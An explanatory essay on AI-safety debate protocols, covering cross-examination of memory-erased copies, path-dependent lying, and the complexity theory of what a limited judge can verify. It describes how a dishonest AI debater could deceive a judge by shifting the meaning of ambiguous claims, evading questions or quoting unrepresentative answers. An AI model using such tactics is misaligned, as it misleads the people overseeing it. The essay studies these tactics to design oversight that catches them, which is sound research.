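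By the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had replaced free discussion with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, so that neither gets to set the terms alone:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims. The position and the claims together can take up no more than 250 characters, roughly two sentences.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, again in 250 characters.
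3. For each objection, the debater who receives it must either concede it, in which case it becomes part of their argument, or challenge it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.

The debate continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, reading the earlier rounds only for context, and that debater wins the debate. The team hadn't worked out how to choose the objection in step 4, so they let the dishonest debater choose it, which made the test harder for the honest side.

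Judges were to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. A debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. Judging this way is easier than weighing two complicated cases against each other, and it makes a proven contradiction very valuable.

Under these rules, a debater can't leave an objection unanswered, and the judge doesn't have to remember it. But nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and each new round separates a claim from the argument around it. The stricter format therefore made the debates more vulnerable to ambiguity.

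### One sentence, two meanings

In one of the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater (Alice) argued that losing the air makes the iceberg float lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so a 900-kilogram iceberg displaces 900 litres. Suppose that 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of trapped air are below the waterline at first. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg settles until 900 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice alone now displaces 200 litres more than before, but the ice and air together also displaced 900 litres at the start, so the water level hasn't changed.

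Alice's argument has two premises:

1. The displacement of the iceberg increases.
2. If the displacement of the iceberg increases, the water spills over.

The first premise is true only if "the iceberg" means just the ice, and the second is true only if it means the ice and the air inside it. Neither meaning makes both premises true, but Alice never has to defend both. If Bob, the honest debater, attacks the first premise, she says she meant just the ice, and if he attacks the second, she says she meant the air as well.

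A complete transcript doesn't prevent this, because it contains only Alice's original sentence and one later explanation of what she meant, and the two are consistent. She would have given the other explanation only if Bob had attacked the other premise, which he didn't. A commitment store has the same weakness. It would correctly list "the iceberg's displacement increases" among Alice's commitments without recording which meaning she is committed to.

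A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues compared this to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesses get close, as long as the new word fits all the answers so far. Someone who checked all the questions and answers would find no contradiction.

Bob can try to explain the trick to the judge by saying that Alice needed the total displacement to rise when she argued that the water would spill over, but is now defending only a claim about the ice. This kind of reply didn't work reliably in the 2019 debates. It takes up a lot of Bob's 250 characters, and the judge has to keep two meanings and two premises in mind to follow it. Volume and displacement are also fairly easy ideas, so the team expected the problem to be worse in harder subjects.

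The judge can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters also do it all the time. Even "the displacement due to the iceberg" can be read in several ways besides the two above. It might mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline or the water its weight pushes aside, and it might include the air the iceberg displaces above the surface.

When a phrase has two meanings, Bob can ask Alice which one she intends before he chooses a premise to attack. But ten independent ambiguities of this kind give 1,024 possible readings, and if Bob settles all ten in the main debate, he has little space left for his own argument. If he leaves even one open, Alice may be able to exploit it.

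Another option is to make both debaters write out their arguments in full before the debate starts. A reader suggested this in a comment on the follow-up post *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020). Someone replied that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out completely, and debate is meant for much longer ones.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Alice's trick depends on knowing which premise Bob has attacked. If Bob could question her as she was when she wrote the argument, she wouldn't know which meaning was going to be useful. This isn't possible with a person, but it is with a computer program. In the version of *cross-examination* that Barnes and colleagues added to their rules, it works like this:

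1. When Alice submits her argument, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Bob notices the ambiguity and writes a question for the copy, of up to 200 characters. He asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.
3. The copy answers, also in up to 200 characters, knowing nothing about the later debate.
4. If the answer is "only the ice", Bob attacks the second premise, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean a higher water level. If it is "the ice and the air", he attacks the first, because the air doesn't sink lower in the water. It escapes.
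5. If Alice then switches to the other meaning, Bob quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges a debater quotes. Bob can therefore ask about many things without using up the judge's ten minutes. When he quotes an exchange, it takes the place of an argument he could have made in that round.

Bob's question can still reveal that the air matters, and a clever copy might use that to try to guess how the debate will go. If Bob asks before he attacks, the copy has little to guess, because he will choose which premise to attack after hearing the answer. Asking about an old statement late in the debate is riskier, because the wording of the question may reveal what has happened since then.

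Barnes and colleagues give a simpler example with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but Alice claims there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Unlike in the earlier prime-counting debate, she can make the counts add up without putting herself at a disadvantage, because she has quietly counted 5 twice. If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7.

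So before objecting, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and less than or equal to 10. Only 7 fits that description, so Bob attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5 in the range, the second count would have been correct, and Bob would have attacked the step from the two counts to the total, because the ranges would overlap. Either answer gives Bob a small claim to attack that the judge can check.

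Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. They also showed that, in an idealised mathematical model, it greatly widens the range of problems debate can settle, from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP.

### Consistent or quoted

The general argument for cross-examination is that it puts Alice in a dilemma. If her copies all answer the same way, Bob is as well off as if she had written down every detail of her argument in advance, and he can go straight to the flaw. If their answers vary, he can show the judge two that conflict. The 2019 rules let a debater ask a moderate number of copies, perhaps ten, the same question and choose which answer to quote.

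A short calculation shows how often Bob would find a conflict. Suppose each copy independently says "only the ice" with probability p, and otherwise says "the ice and the air". The probability that k copies all give the same answer is

p^k + (1 − p)^k

| Probability of "only the ice" | 5 copies all agree | 10 copies all agree | 30 copies all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
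| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

If Alice has no settled meaning in mind and each copy is equally likely to choose either of two meanings, questioning ten copies almost always produces a conflict. If the copies choose one meaning 90% of the time, questioning ten produces no conflict in about a third of debates. Bob would need to question 29 copies for a 95% chance of finding a conflict, or 299 if they chose one meaning 99% of the time.

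Cross-examination can still catch a liar who is nearly consistent, because Bob only needs one copy that contradicts Alice herself. Suppose her copies say "only the ice" 90% of the time, and Bob attacks the premise that is false on that reading. Alice has to switch to "the ice and the air" to defend it. Each copy has a 90% chance of having said "only the ice", so with two copies Bob has a 99% chance of getting an answer he can use against her. Even if the copies choose each reading half the time, ten of them will give him such an answer in 99.9% of debates. A liar who answers almost consistently is therefore the easiest to catch once she departs from her usual answer.

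In a harder version of the problem, the argument is far too long to write down, and Bob has to know which of an enormous number of details to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters, as copies of the same model, each know everything the other knows, so Bob can predict what Alice would say. One commenter doubted this, arguing that if two copies of a person each had a puzzle to solve, they would concentrate on their own puzzles and neither would know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, but described this as an uncertain detail.

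The formula also assumes that the copies' answers are independent, which for a language model depends on the settings. If the software always picks the most likely next word, every copy will give the same answer to the same question, even if the model has never worked out a position. This doesn't hurt Bob, because he can hold Alice to an answer that never changes.

Repeated questioning is more worrying when a dishonest debater questions copies of an honest one. Suppose an honest debater misreads the question or misstates its own view in 2% of answers. Ten questions give the dishonest debater an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and a hundred give it an 87% chance. Under the 2019 rules, it could show the judge that one answer and leave out the rest. It would be safer to tell the judge how all the copies answered. That would help the judge distinguish an occasional slip, which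 might produce a 98 to 2 split, from a debater that hasn't decided what it means, which might produce 55 to 45.

### Refusing to be specific

Alice can also try to avoid both halves of the dilemma by never saying anything definite. When Bob asks a copy whether a claim is true, it might reply that the claim is badly framed, so calling it true or false would be a mistake.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that Bob should rephrase the question to address the complaint and, if that fails, quote the reply as evidence of evasiveness. They also argue that evasion makes it harder for Alice to build an argument, because she needs specific claims. If her copy wouldn't say whether a claim was true, Bob can quote the refusal when she relies on that claim later. They don't think this settles the matter. If some dishonest strategy does defeat cross-examination, they expect it to combine evasion with inconsistency.

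How much Alice hurts her case by refusing to answer depends on the judge, and some questions deserve a refusal. Barnes and Christiano give the example of whether the king of France is bald. France has no king, so "yes" and "no" are both misleading, and an honest debater should say so. A dishonest debater can raise a similar objection to a good question, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell the difference.

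By the end of 2020, the team had changed the format in a way that helps with this. Each debater now answered a question, and the two argued about which answer was better rather than whether a claim was true. If Alice's answer is vague and Bob's is specific, the judge can compare them without deciding whether Alice had a good excuse for being vague. The team also added to each round a question about which side the answers so far supported, so that an honest debater could attack a misleading argument even if each statement in it was true.

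### Cross-examination without copies

The team still had to test its rules on people, who can't be restored to an earlier state. Barnes and colleagues describe two substitutes.

One is *backtracking*. If Alice's answer to a question about an earlier statement surprises Bob, they go back to the round where she made it. She confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. If they finish a debate without backtracking, each could predict the other's answers to every question that mattered, which has the same effect as committing to those answers at the start. A debater who expected to lose could keep backtracking forever, so this only works if both players act in good faith. In the 2020 version, they also explain to each other in advance, as fully as they can, how they intend to answer.

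The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. While they debate, Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge can't. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning to suit the situation, he can challenge her:

1. Alice's partner comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and answers Bob's question about it.
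2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told which is whose, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner.
3. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

If Alice had a clear meaning and wrote it down, her partner should give the same answer she did, while Bob's partner can only guess. If she changed her meaning to escape an attack, her answer and her partner's should differ in a predictable way. The team hadn't tested these rules when it published them.

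One commenter pointed out that a team that guesses blindly will be right half the time, so a dishonest team that thinks it has only a 30% chance of persuading the judge should challenge immediately, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. The commenter thought a workable rule would have to give a baseless challenge almost no chance of winning.

The same commenter noticed that the challenge leaks information, because Bob's partner reads the whole debate while Alice's partner reads only the beginning. A struggling team could issue a challenge just to bring its absent partner up to date. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

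Another proposal was to stick to yes-or-no questions. Alice and her partner would each answer, and Bob would win if their answers differed. Nobody would have to guess, so a blind challenge would lose its 50% chance of success. But this rewards Bob for asking deliberately obscure questions unrelated to the debate, such as an elaborate variation on whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. If two honest partners each lean the same way with a probability of 90%, they will still disagree 18% of the time, according to the formula from the previous section. If they have to guess, they will disagree half the time.

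Alice and her partner could also protect themselves by agreeing to say "yes" to everything. One reader suggested asking one partner the question and the other its opposite. Another replied that Bob could phrase the question so that a "yes" would help his own argument. Open questions don't have this problem, but someone has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. A simple text comparison would treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction.

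Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version without the guessing. The absent partner reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers the other side's questions about it directly. This gives debaters a strong reason to write clear notes about what they mean, because their partner has no other way to find out. This version is also closer to questioning a saved copy, although a partner is a different person and may honestly misunderstand the notes.

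Some of these objections apply only to people. A saved copy of a model remembers everything the debater knew when it was saved, so it doesn't depend on notes, and it doesn't return to the game with information for its team. Obscure questions are still a problem, since even two copies of an honest model might answer them differently. A sensible rule would let the judge ignore any inconsistency that doesn't affect the argument, but a liar caught in a contradiction would then insist it was irrelevant.

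### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind described the idea again in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of its research plans. The paper calls the problem *path-dependent lying*. The possible ways a debate could go form a branching tree, and a dishonest debater could call a statement true on one path and false on another, as Alice does with her iceberg. Since any actual debate follows only one path, the two answers never appear in the same transcript.

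The proposed solution is to let a debater, at any point, erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent is penalized for contradicting it. This is stricter than the 2019 rules, which only let a debater quote the answer and let the judge decide how much weight to give it. The penalty makes the answer something like an entry in a commitment store.

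Asking for "true" or "false" doesn't remove ambiguity, however. If Bob asks whether the iceberg's displacement increases, the copy can say "true", and Alice can still use either meaning. He has to ask about a statement that distinguishes the two meanings, such as "the total volume of ice and air below the waterline increases". To do that, he must already have noticed the ambiguity.

The penalty also brings back the problem of retraction. If an honest debater has corrected a slip, such as the miscounted primes in the earlier example, a copy with no memory of the debate might well repeat it, because the copy would have lost the correction too. If every contradiction with an erased copy were penalized, the honest debater would lose points for correcting itself. It would be fairer to penalize a debater only for relying on the new answer without admitting that it has changed, which is roughly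 how the 2019 format treats a conceded objection.

### No test with language models yet

There seems to be no published experiment in which language models debate and question memory-erased copies of each other. This is surprising, because it is technically easy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, defines cross-examination as questioning independent copies that can't communicate, and notes that with a language model this only requires removing the debate's earlier messages from the text the model receives. To question Alice as she was in round two, Bob's software doesn't need a saved copy of her. It sends the same model the transcript up to round two, followed by his question.

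That paper suggests removing every message, which is slightly different from going back to an earlier point in the debate. A copy that has never seen the debate can judge whether a scientific claim is true, but it can't explain what Alice meant by "the iceberg" because it hasn't read her sentence. For questions about meaning, the copy needs to see the debate up to and including the statement. If Alice reasoned privately before writing it, the copy probably needs that reasoning too, since otherwise it has to work out her meaning from the words alone.

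Researchers have continued to use the idea in proposals and theory. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier, and the debaters can also inspect the internal workings of each other's earlier copies. Holland and colleagues analyse cross-examination mathematically. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that questioning earlier copies was one of the things that had made their approach "feel a lot more promising", but she had stopped working on debate by then.

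Experimenters have mostly tested simpler formats. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study with human debaters, went back to free text but let debaters quote evidence and let the judge take part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, language models argue for three rounds before a judge decides. Their instructions forbid them to concede or abandon their assigned statement, whereas the 2019 format relied on debaters conceding objections they couldn't answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives each debater a plan of what to say and has it respond to a fixed version of the opponent's claim instead of the opponent's own words. This helps researchers study how style affects a judge, but it leaves a debater little room to change its meaning partway through.

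Google DeepMind has also trained language models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, two models argue about mathematics problems with known answers, and a third model judges the debate and provides the reward. A similar setup could show whether training with cross-examination makes models more consistent or just more evasive. It could also test Barnes and colleagues' worry that, under their own rules, the game may have no stable equilibrium for training to reach.

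*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitive debater, recommends borrowing from American policy debate, where three minutes of cross-examination follow each opening speech. After finding the 2020 posts, the author added that it would be interesting to resume that work with current models. Two other former debaters who now work on AI debate replied that human formats mostly show how debates go wrong. Under competitive pressure, people learn to speak extremely fast and use whatever buzzwords the judges reward. Cross-examination in policy debate also differs from questioning a memory-erased copy, because the speaker remembers everything said so far and can adjust each answer to fit it, as Alice does with her iceberg.

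In a small first experiment, researchers could take existing debates between language models and find statements with two possible meanings. They could then ask ten copies of the speaker, each with no memory of anything after the statement, which meaning it intended. The share of copies that gave the more common answer would be an estimate of p. Comparing p for honest and dishonest debaters would show whether dishonest ones are less settled about what they mean. Nobody has measured this yet.

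## How much more can a limited judge verify when debaters see less?

Barnes and colleagues' mathematical claim for cross-examination, that it takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, is about a judge with little time and debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE and NEXP are *complexity classes*, which group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as questions get longer. Four classes matter most here, with n standing for the length of the question:

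- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.
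- NEXP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in *exponential time*, such as 2ⁿ steps. The solution may itself be exponentially long.

Suppose a short formula determines which of 2ⁿ radio masts interfere with each other, and the question is whether three frequencies are enough for the masts in every interfering pair to use different ones. This problem is in NEXP. If n is 100, a solution has to assign a frequency to each of about 10³⁰ masts, so no debater could write it down.

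Each class on the list contains the ones above it. NEXP certainly includes problems outside P. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser write in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that most theorists believe it also includes problems outside PSPACE. If that belief is wrong, the step from PSPACE to NEXP adds no new problems.

### What an ordinary debate can settle

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time. Alice speaks first and tries to make H accept her claim, while Bob tries to make H reject it. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

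∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice needs a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a good answer (x₂), and so on. If nobody speaks, H can settle only problems in P. If Alice makes a single statement, H can check a proposed solution, so debate covers NP. Each further statement may enlarge this class, and once the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

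It can't go further, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out the winner without holding the debate. The computer tries every possible debate. It writes one down, notes who wins, erases the last statement, tries an alternative, and moves back a statement when the alternatives run out. This *backtracking search* might take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer never stores much more than one transcript. The judge has to read the transcript in polynomial time, so its length is polynomial, and the search needs only polynomial memory.

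A short debate can still settle a dispute about a very long computation. Suppose a procedure runs for about a billion (2³⁰) steps, and its state, meaning everything in its memory at one moment, takes up a thousand bits. Alice claims to know the final state, and Bob asks for the state halfway through. If her final state is false, at least one half of the computation contains a mistake, and Bob picks that half, much as he did with the ranges of prime numbers. After 30 such choices, the judge has read about 30,000 bits, and Alice and Bob disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

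Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. They don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### When the states are too large to describe

The halving method works only if Alice can write down the middle state. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation whose states are larger than the whole transcript, so she can describe them only vaguely.

For example, in a row of lamps, the lit lamp goes out at each step and the next one lights up. Lamp 1 is lit at the start, so lamp 9 is lit after eight steps, but Alice claims that it is lamp 11. After four steps, the true state is lamp 5, while her claim about the end requires lamp 7. If she only has room to say "one lamp is lit", she can use the iceberg trick again, saying that she meant lamp 5 if Bob disputes the first four steps and lamp 7 if he disputes the last four.

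Bob can get through the first round by asking, before he chooses a half, whether lamp 5 is lit. This works because the start and the end are both definite, so each allows only one middle state. With billions of lamps that can light up in any pattern, Alice has described both ends of the disputed interval only vaguely after a couple of rounds. Exponentially many middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even though no state fits both. Each answer about one lamp still leaves her too many patterns to choose from. Barnes and colleagues conclude that no polynomial number of questions will tell Bob which half contains the mistake.

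Cross-examination lets Bob put each question, such as whether lamp 5 is lit after four steps, to a separate copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate. If, for every lamp and every step, the copies give one of the two answers more than half the time, these majority answers form a complete record of the computation. Nobody has to write this record down, and Alice can't change it during the debate.

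If that record starts correctly and ends in her false final state, it must break the rules at some step. Bob, who knows how the copies usually answer, keeps choosing the half that contains this step. Eventually Alice has to describe the few lamps that the step depends on. If her description matches the record, the judge can see that the step is illegal. If she describes a lamp differently, Bob questions copies about that lamp until a copy contradicts her.

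### The argument for NEXP

The lamp computation follows fixed rules from a known start. In a NEXP problem, Alice must also find a solution, such as the list of frequencies for the radio masts.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that three frequencies are enough. Bob names two masts that interfere, and the judge asks one copy of Alice for the frequency of the first mast and another copy for the frequency of the second. If the copies always give the same answer about the same mast, their answers form a complete list of frequencies. No list with only three frequencies works, so some interfering pair must share a frequency, and Bob names that pair. The judge reads only two names and two answers, even though the list has 10³⁰ entries. If Alice had remembered her first answer, she would have chosen a different frequency for the second mast.

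Copies that answer at random would often pass this test, because two random choices among three frequencies differ two thirds of the time. Bob therefore needs to be able to ask two copies about the same mast. Random answers would then conflict two thirds of the time, while copies of an honest debater with a fixed list would always agree.

Theorists knew long before AI debate that games like this one capture exactly the problems in NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund cite two such games in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. In Peterson and Reif's game, two allies who can't communicate face an opponent who talks to both. In Simon and Orponen's, the opponent faces an *oracle*, a fixed table that gives the same answer to a question no matter what came before. In their writeup, Barnes and colleagues work through the case where Alice's copies lean towards one answer,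 and leave the full proof for debate to a separate document.

NEXP is also the limit if Bob can question copies of Alice but keeps his own memory. A computer could guess a table of what Alice and her copies would say in every situation, then check it against everything Bob might do. The table is exponentially long and checking it takes exponential time, which NEXP allows.

Each false list of frequencies contains a bad pair, but the pair differs from list to list, so this argument doesn't give Bob one plan that beats every lie. It relies on Barnes and colleagues' assumption that Bob can predict how Alice's copies would answer. Alice would like the copies to agree on a list he can't predict.

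Barnes and colleagues compare her position to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. A predictable team loses to its opponents, and teammates who choose at random fail to match. Barnes and colleagues therefore suspect that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium.

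### Suspects in separate rooms

The theory of *interactive proofs* replaces the opposing debaters with *provers*, who all try to convince the judge of the same claim. Fortnow and colleagues compare two provers to two suspects whom Scotland Yard is questioning about a bank robbery. Innocent suspects are more convincing when they corroborate each other's stories from separate rooms.

A single prover who remembers the conversation can convince a polynomial-time judge of true answers to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that ordinary debate covers. Babai and colleagues proved that using two provers who can't communicate raises the limit to exactly NEXP.

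Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that separated provers are equivalent to an oracle. In a simple version of the proof, the judge asks the first prover a list of questions, then asks the second prover one of them at random. The second prover hasn't heard the others, so if the first adjusted an answer to suit earlier questions, it may not match the second prover's answer. With 100 questions, the judge catches such a mismatch at least 1% of the time. After 1,000 repetitions, the provers' chance of escaping detection is below 0.005%. An oracle's answers are fixed in advance, whereas a single prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far. Babai and colleagues attribute the whole jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this "seemingly slight difference".

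The judge in these proofs asks random questions instead of relying on Bob. If only one pair among 10³⁰ masts were bad, random checks of the list would almost never find it. Babai and colleagues solve this by having the provers answer questions about a polynomial that encodes the list, so that one false claim forces errors that random questions are likely to find.

Their algebra requires rules that the judge can write as an exact formula. It fails when some steps depend on a *black box*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Fortnow and colleagues constructed a black box for which separated provers can't prove even some claims that a single short counterexample would refute if they were false. Human judgement is such a black box in AI debate, and that is a good reason to keep Bob, who can point to a mistake without any algebra.

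### Naming the faulty step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for a form of debate in which honest debaters need little more computing power than it takes to answer the question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the question is one that a step-by-step procedure can answer, and some steps call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has an obvious flaw. Their protocol with cross-examination is short:

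1. Alice writes out the complete record of the procedure.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If it does, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the ones it depends on, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself. If Alice has followed the procedure correctly, no such entry exists. The honest side therefore always wins, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, as long as human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question.

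The theorem expresses the costs as three numbers:

(O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1))

The first is the running time of each honest debater, the second is the judge's running time, and the third is the number of times the judge consults human judgement. T is the number of steps in the procedure, and l is the length in bits of one question to a human. O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a bound that doesn't grow with the procedure. The log T comes from the number of bits needed to name one step, which is about 20 for a procedure with a million steps.

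Without cross-examination, the judge's time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the procedure uses, because halving makes the judge read complete middle states. If the procedure fills 500,000 bits and a question to a human takes 5,000 bits, cross-examination reduces the judge's work by a factor of about 100, ignoring the constants. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a separate measure, *debate query complexity*, which is the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly.

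Bob doesn't need to question a copy in this protocol. The record has only T entries, so Alice can write it down before Bob names a step, and she can't change it afterward. When the record is too long to write down, questioning memory-erased copies holds her to her answers in the same way.

A second theorem covers human judgement that varies. For each step, Alice estimates the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. Since either debater might cheat on the draw, each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. The result is random if at least one debater is honest, because each copy picks its number without access to the other's.

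In the paper's example, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the procedure is to changes in individual probabilities. If shifting every individual probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ, the judge needs O(K²) judgements for the honest side to win at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. In the worst case, K is about as large as T, and the judge would do less work by checking every step. When K is 1, the number of judgements doesn't grow with T, but with the constants in the published protocol the judge still needs about 20 million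 judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis might reduce this number.

### Hiding Bob's messages from Alice

Another way to limit what Alice knows is to hide some of Bob's messages but let her keep her memory. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz compare this to a debate with a deaf opponent, who learns only what the other side chooses to write on a board. Alice, the *prover*, argues for a claim, and Bob, the *refuter*, argues against it. Bob and the judge see everything. Alice sees all of Bob's messages in a *complete-information debate*, only the ones he makes public in a *partial-information debate*, and none in a *zero-information debate*.

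Much of this work concerns judges with constant memory, meaning the amount doesn't grow with the length of the question. Such a judge can tell whether a text contains an even number of commas, but it can't count the commas if the text can be arbitrarily long. It can reread the question, but it reads the debate only once, from start to finish.

| What Alice sees of Bob's messages | Constant memory | Constant memory and a fixed number of coin tosses | Polynomial time |
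|---|---|---|---|
| All | regular languages | P | PSPACE |
| None | NSPACE(n) | PSPACE | Σ₂P |
| Some | E | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

The judges in the second and fourth columns toss no coins. The *regular languages* are the problems that a constant-memory machine can solve alone, so a complete-information debate gives that judge no advantage. *NSPACE(n)* contains the problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to n if it can guess and answers yes whenever some series of guesses leads to a yes. *E* contains the problems that a machine can solve in at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c. *EXPTIME* is larger and allows any polynomial in n as the exponent.

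Suppose Alice claims that a sliding-block puzzle with n squares has a solution, and she writes out the whole board after every move. The judge can remember only a square or two, so Alice could cheat by moving a block across the board between one position and the next. Bob therefore privately tells the judge to watch a particular square. The judge remembers what is on it and counts n squares ahead to find the same square in the next position. The question is about n squares long, so the judge can use it to measure that distance. Alice doesn't know which square the judge is watching, so she has to copy all of them correctly.

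If Alice could see Bob's message, she would copy that square correctly and cheat on another. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018) similarly note in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* that one of their protocols relies on Alice not knowing when Bob is about to challenge her.

A zero-information debate is enough for a puzzle, because Alice can write out her whole solution alone. In a two-player game, she has to respond to her opponent's moves. A partial-information debate allows this, because Bob can announce his moves publicly and still choose in private which square to watch. This arrangement is the strongest because Alice has to answer Bob's arguments without knowing which of her statements the judge will check.

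Hiding messages doesn't help a judge who has polynomial time and enough memory to store the transcript. Alice can't react to messages she can't see, so Bob can wait until she has finished to choose all his hidden ones. Moving them to the end turns the exchange into an ordinary debate, so the judge still can't verify anything beyond PSPACE. If Bob hides everything, the debate amounts to one long statement from Alice followed by one from Bob, and the judge can verify only problems in Σ₂P, a class that theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE.

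Memory-erased copies of a debater do help this judge, because each copy answers its question without knowing what the other was asked. Hiding Bob's messages from Alice doesn't achieve this, since she still remembers all her own answers. Reordering the messages in an ordinary debate can't achieve it either, because whoever answers second remembers the first question.

### A judge that tosses coins

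Like Bob's hidden message, a secret coin toss can keep Alice from knowing where the judge will look. Demirci and Say (2012) used such coin tosses in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* to prove the results in the third column of the table.

For every problem in P, a simple game-playing machine can solve it with constant memory by keeping several pointers to different places in the question. Alice reports what the machine reads at every pointer. The judge can follow only one pointer, and secretly tosses coins to choose which. If the machine has four pointers and Alice lies about one, the judge has a one in four chance of catching her.

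If the judge misses the lie, it may follow a false computation that never ends. Repeating the test doesn't help if Alice can prevent the first round from finishing. When Demirci and Say counted an endless debate as an error, they could only guarantee an error rate of at most 15/32, or about 47%, for a machine with four fingers.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, September 2026) showed how to make this error as small as desired. When Bob sees Alice misreport a finger, he concedes the round. If the judge was following that finger, it has already caught the lie and rejects her claim. Otherwise, a new round begins with new coin tosses. Alice wins only if she escapes in every round. With four fingers, the error falls below 1% after 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses, however long the question is.

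The method runs into a problem when Bob can hide messages. His hidden moves shift the fingers, so Alice no longer knows what they are touching, and Bob has to make the reports himself. Alice can't tell if he lies, and he has no reason to admit it. Gezer leaves open whether concessions triggered by something else could work.

### Applying the theorems to language models

In the PSPACE and NEXP results, Bob may have to find one false step among exponentially many, which no real model can do in general. Doubly-efficient debate requires far less work from Bob, but it covers only questions whose answers a person could check by reading a complete written argument, given enough time. A later section covers debates where neither side can find the flaw.

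The theorems also assume exact questions, such as whether a lamp is lit, but honest copies can disagree about a phrase like "the iceberg". In doubly-efficient debate, honest debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough and whether debate still works when the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

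The 2018 protocols of Demirci and colleagues also assume that Alice's behaviour is predictable, because Bob has to tell the judge where to look before she has written the passage. Language models usually break this assumption because they choose their words partly at random. If Alice decides at random whether to lie in a particular place, Bob may send the judge to a passage that turns out to be correct. Software that always picks the most likely next word would restore the assumption, as long as it produces the same output every time it runs.

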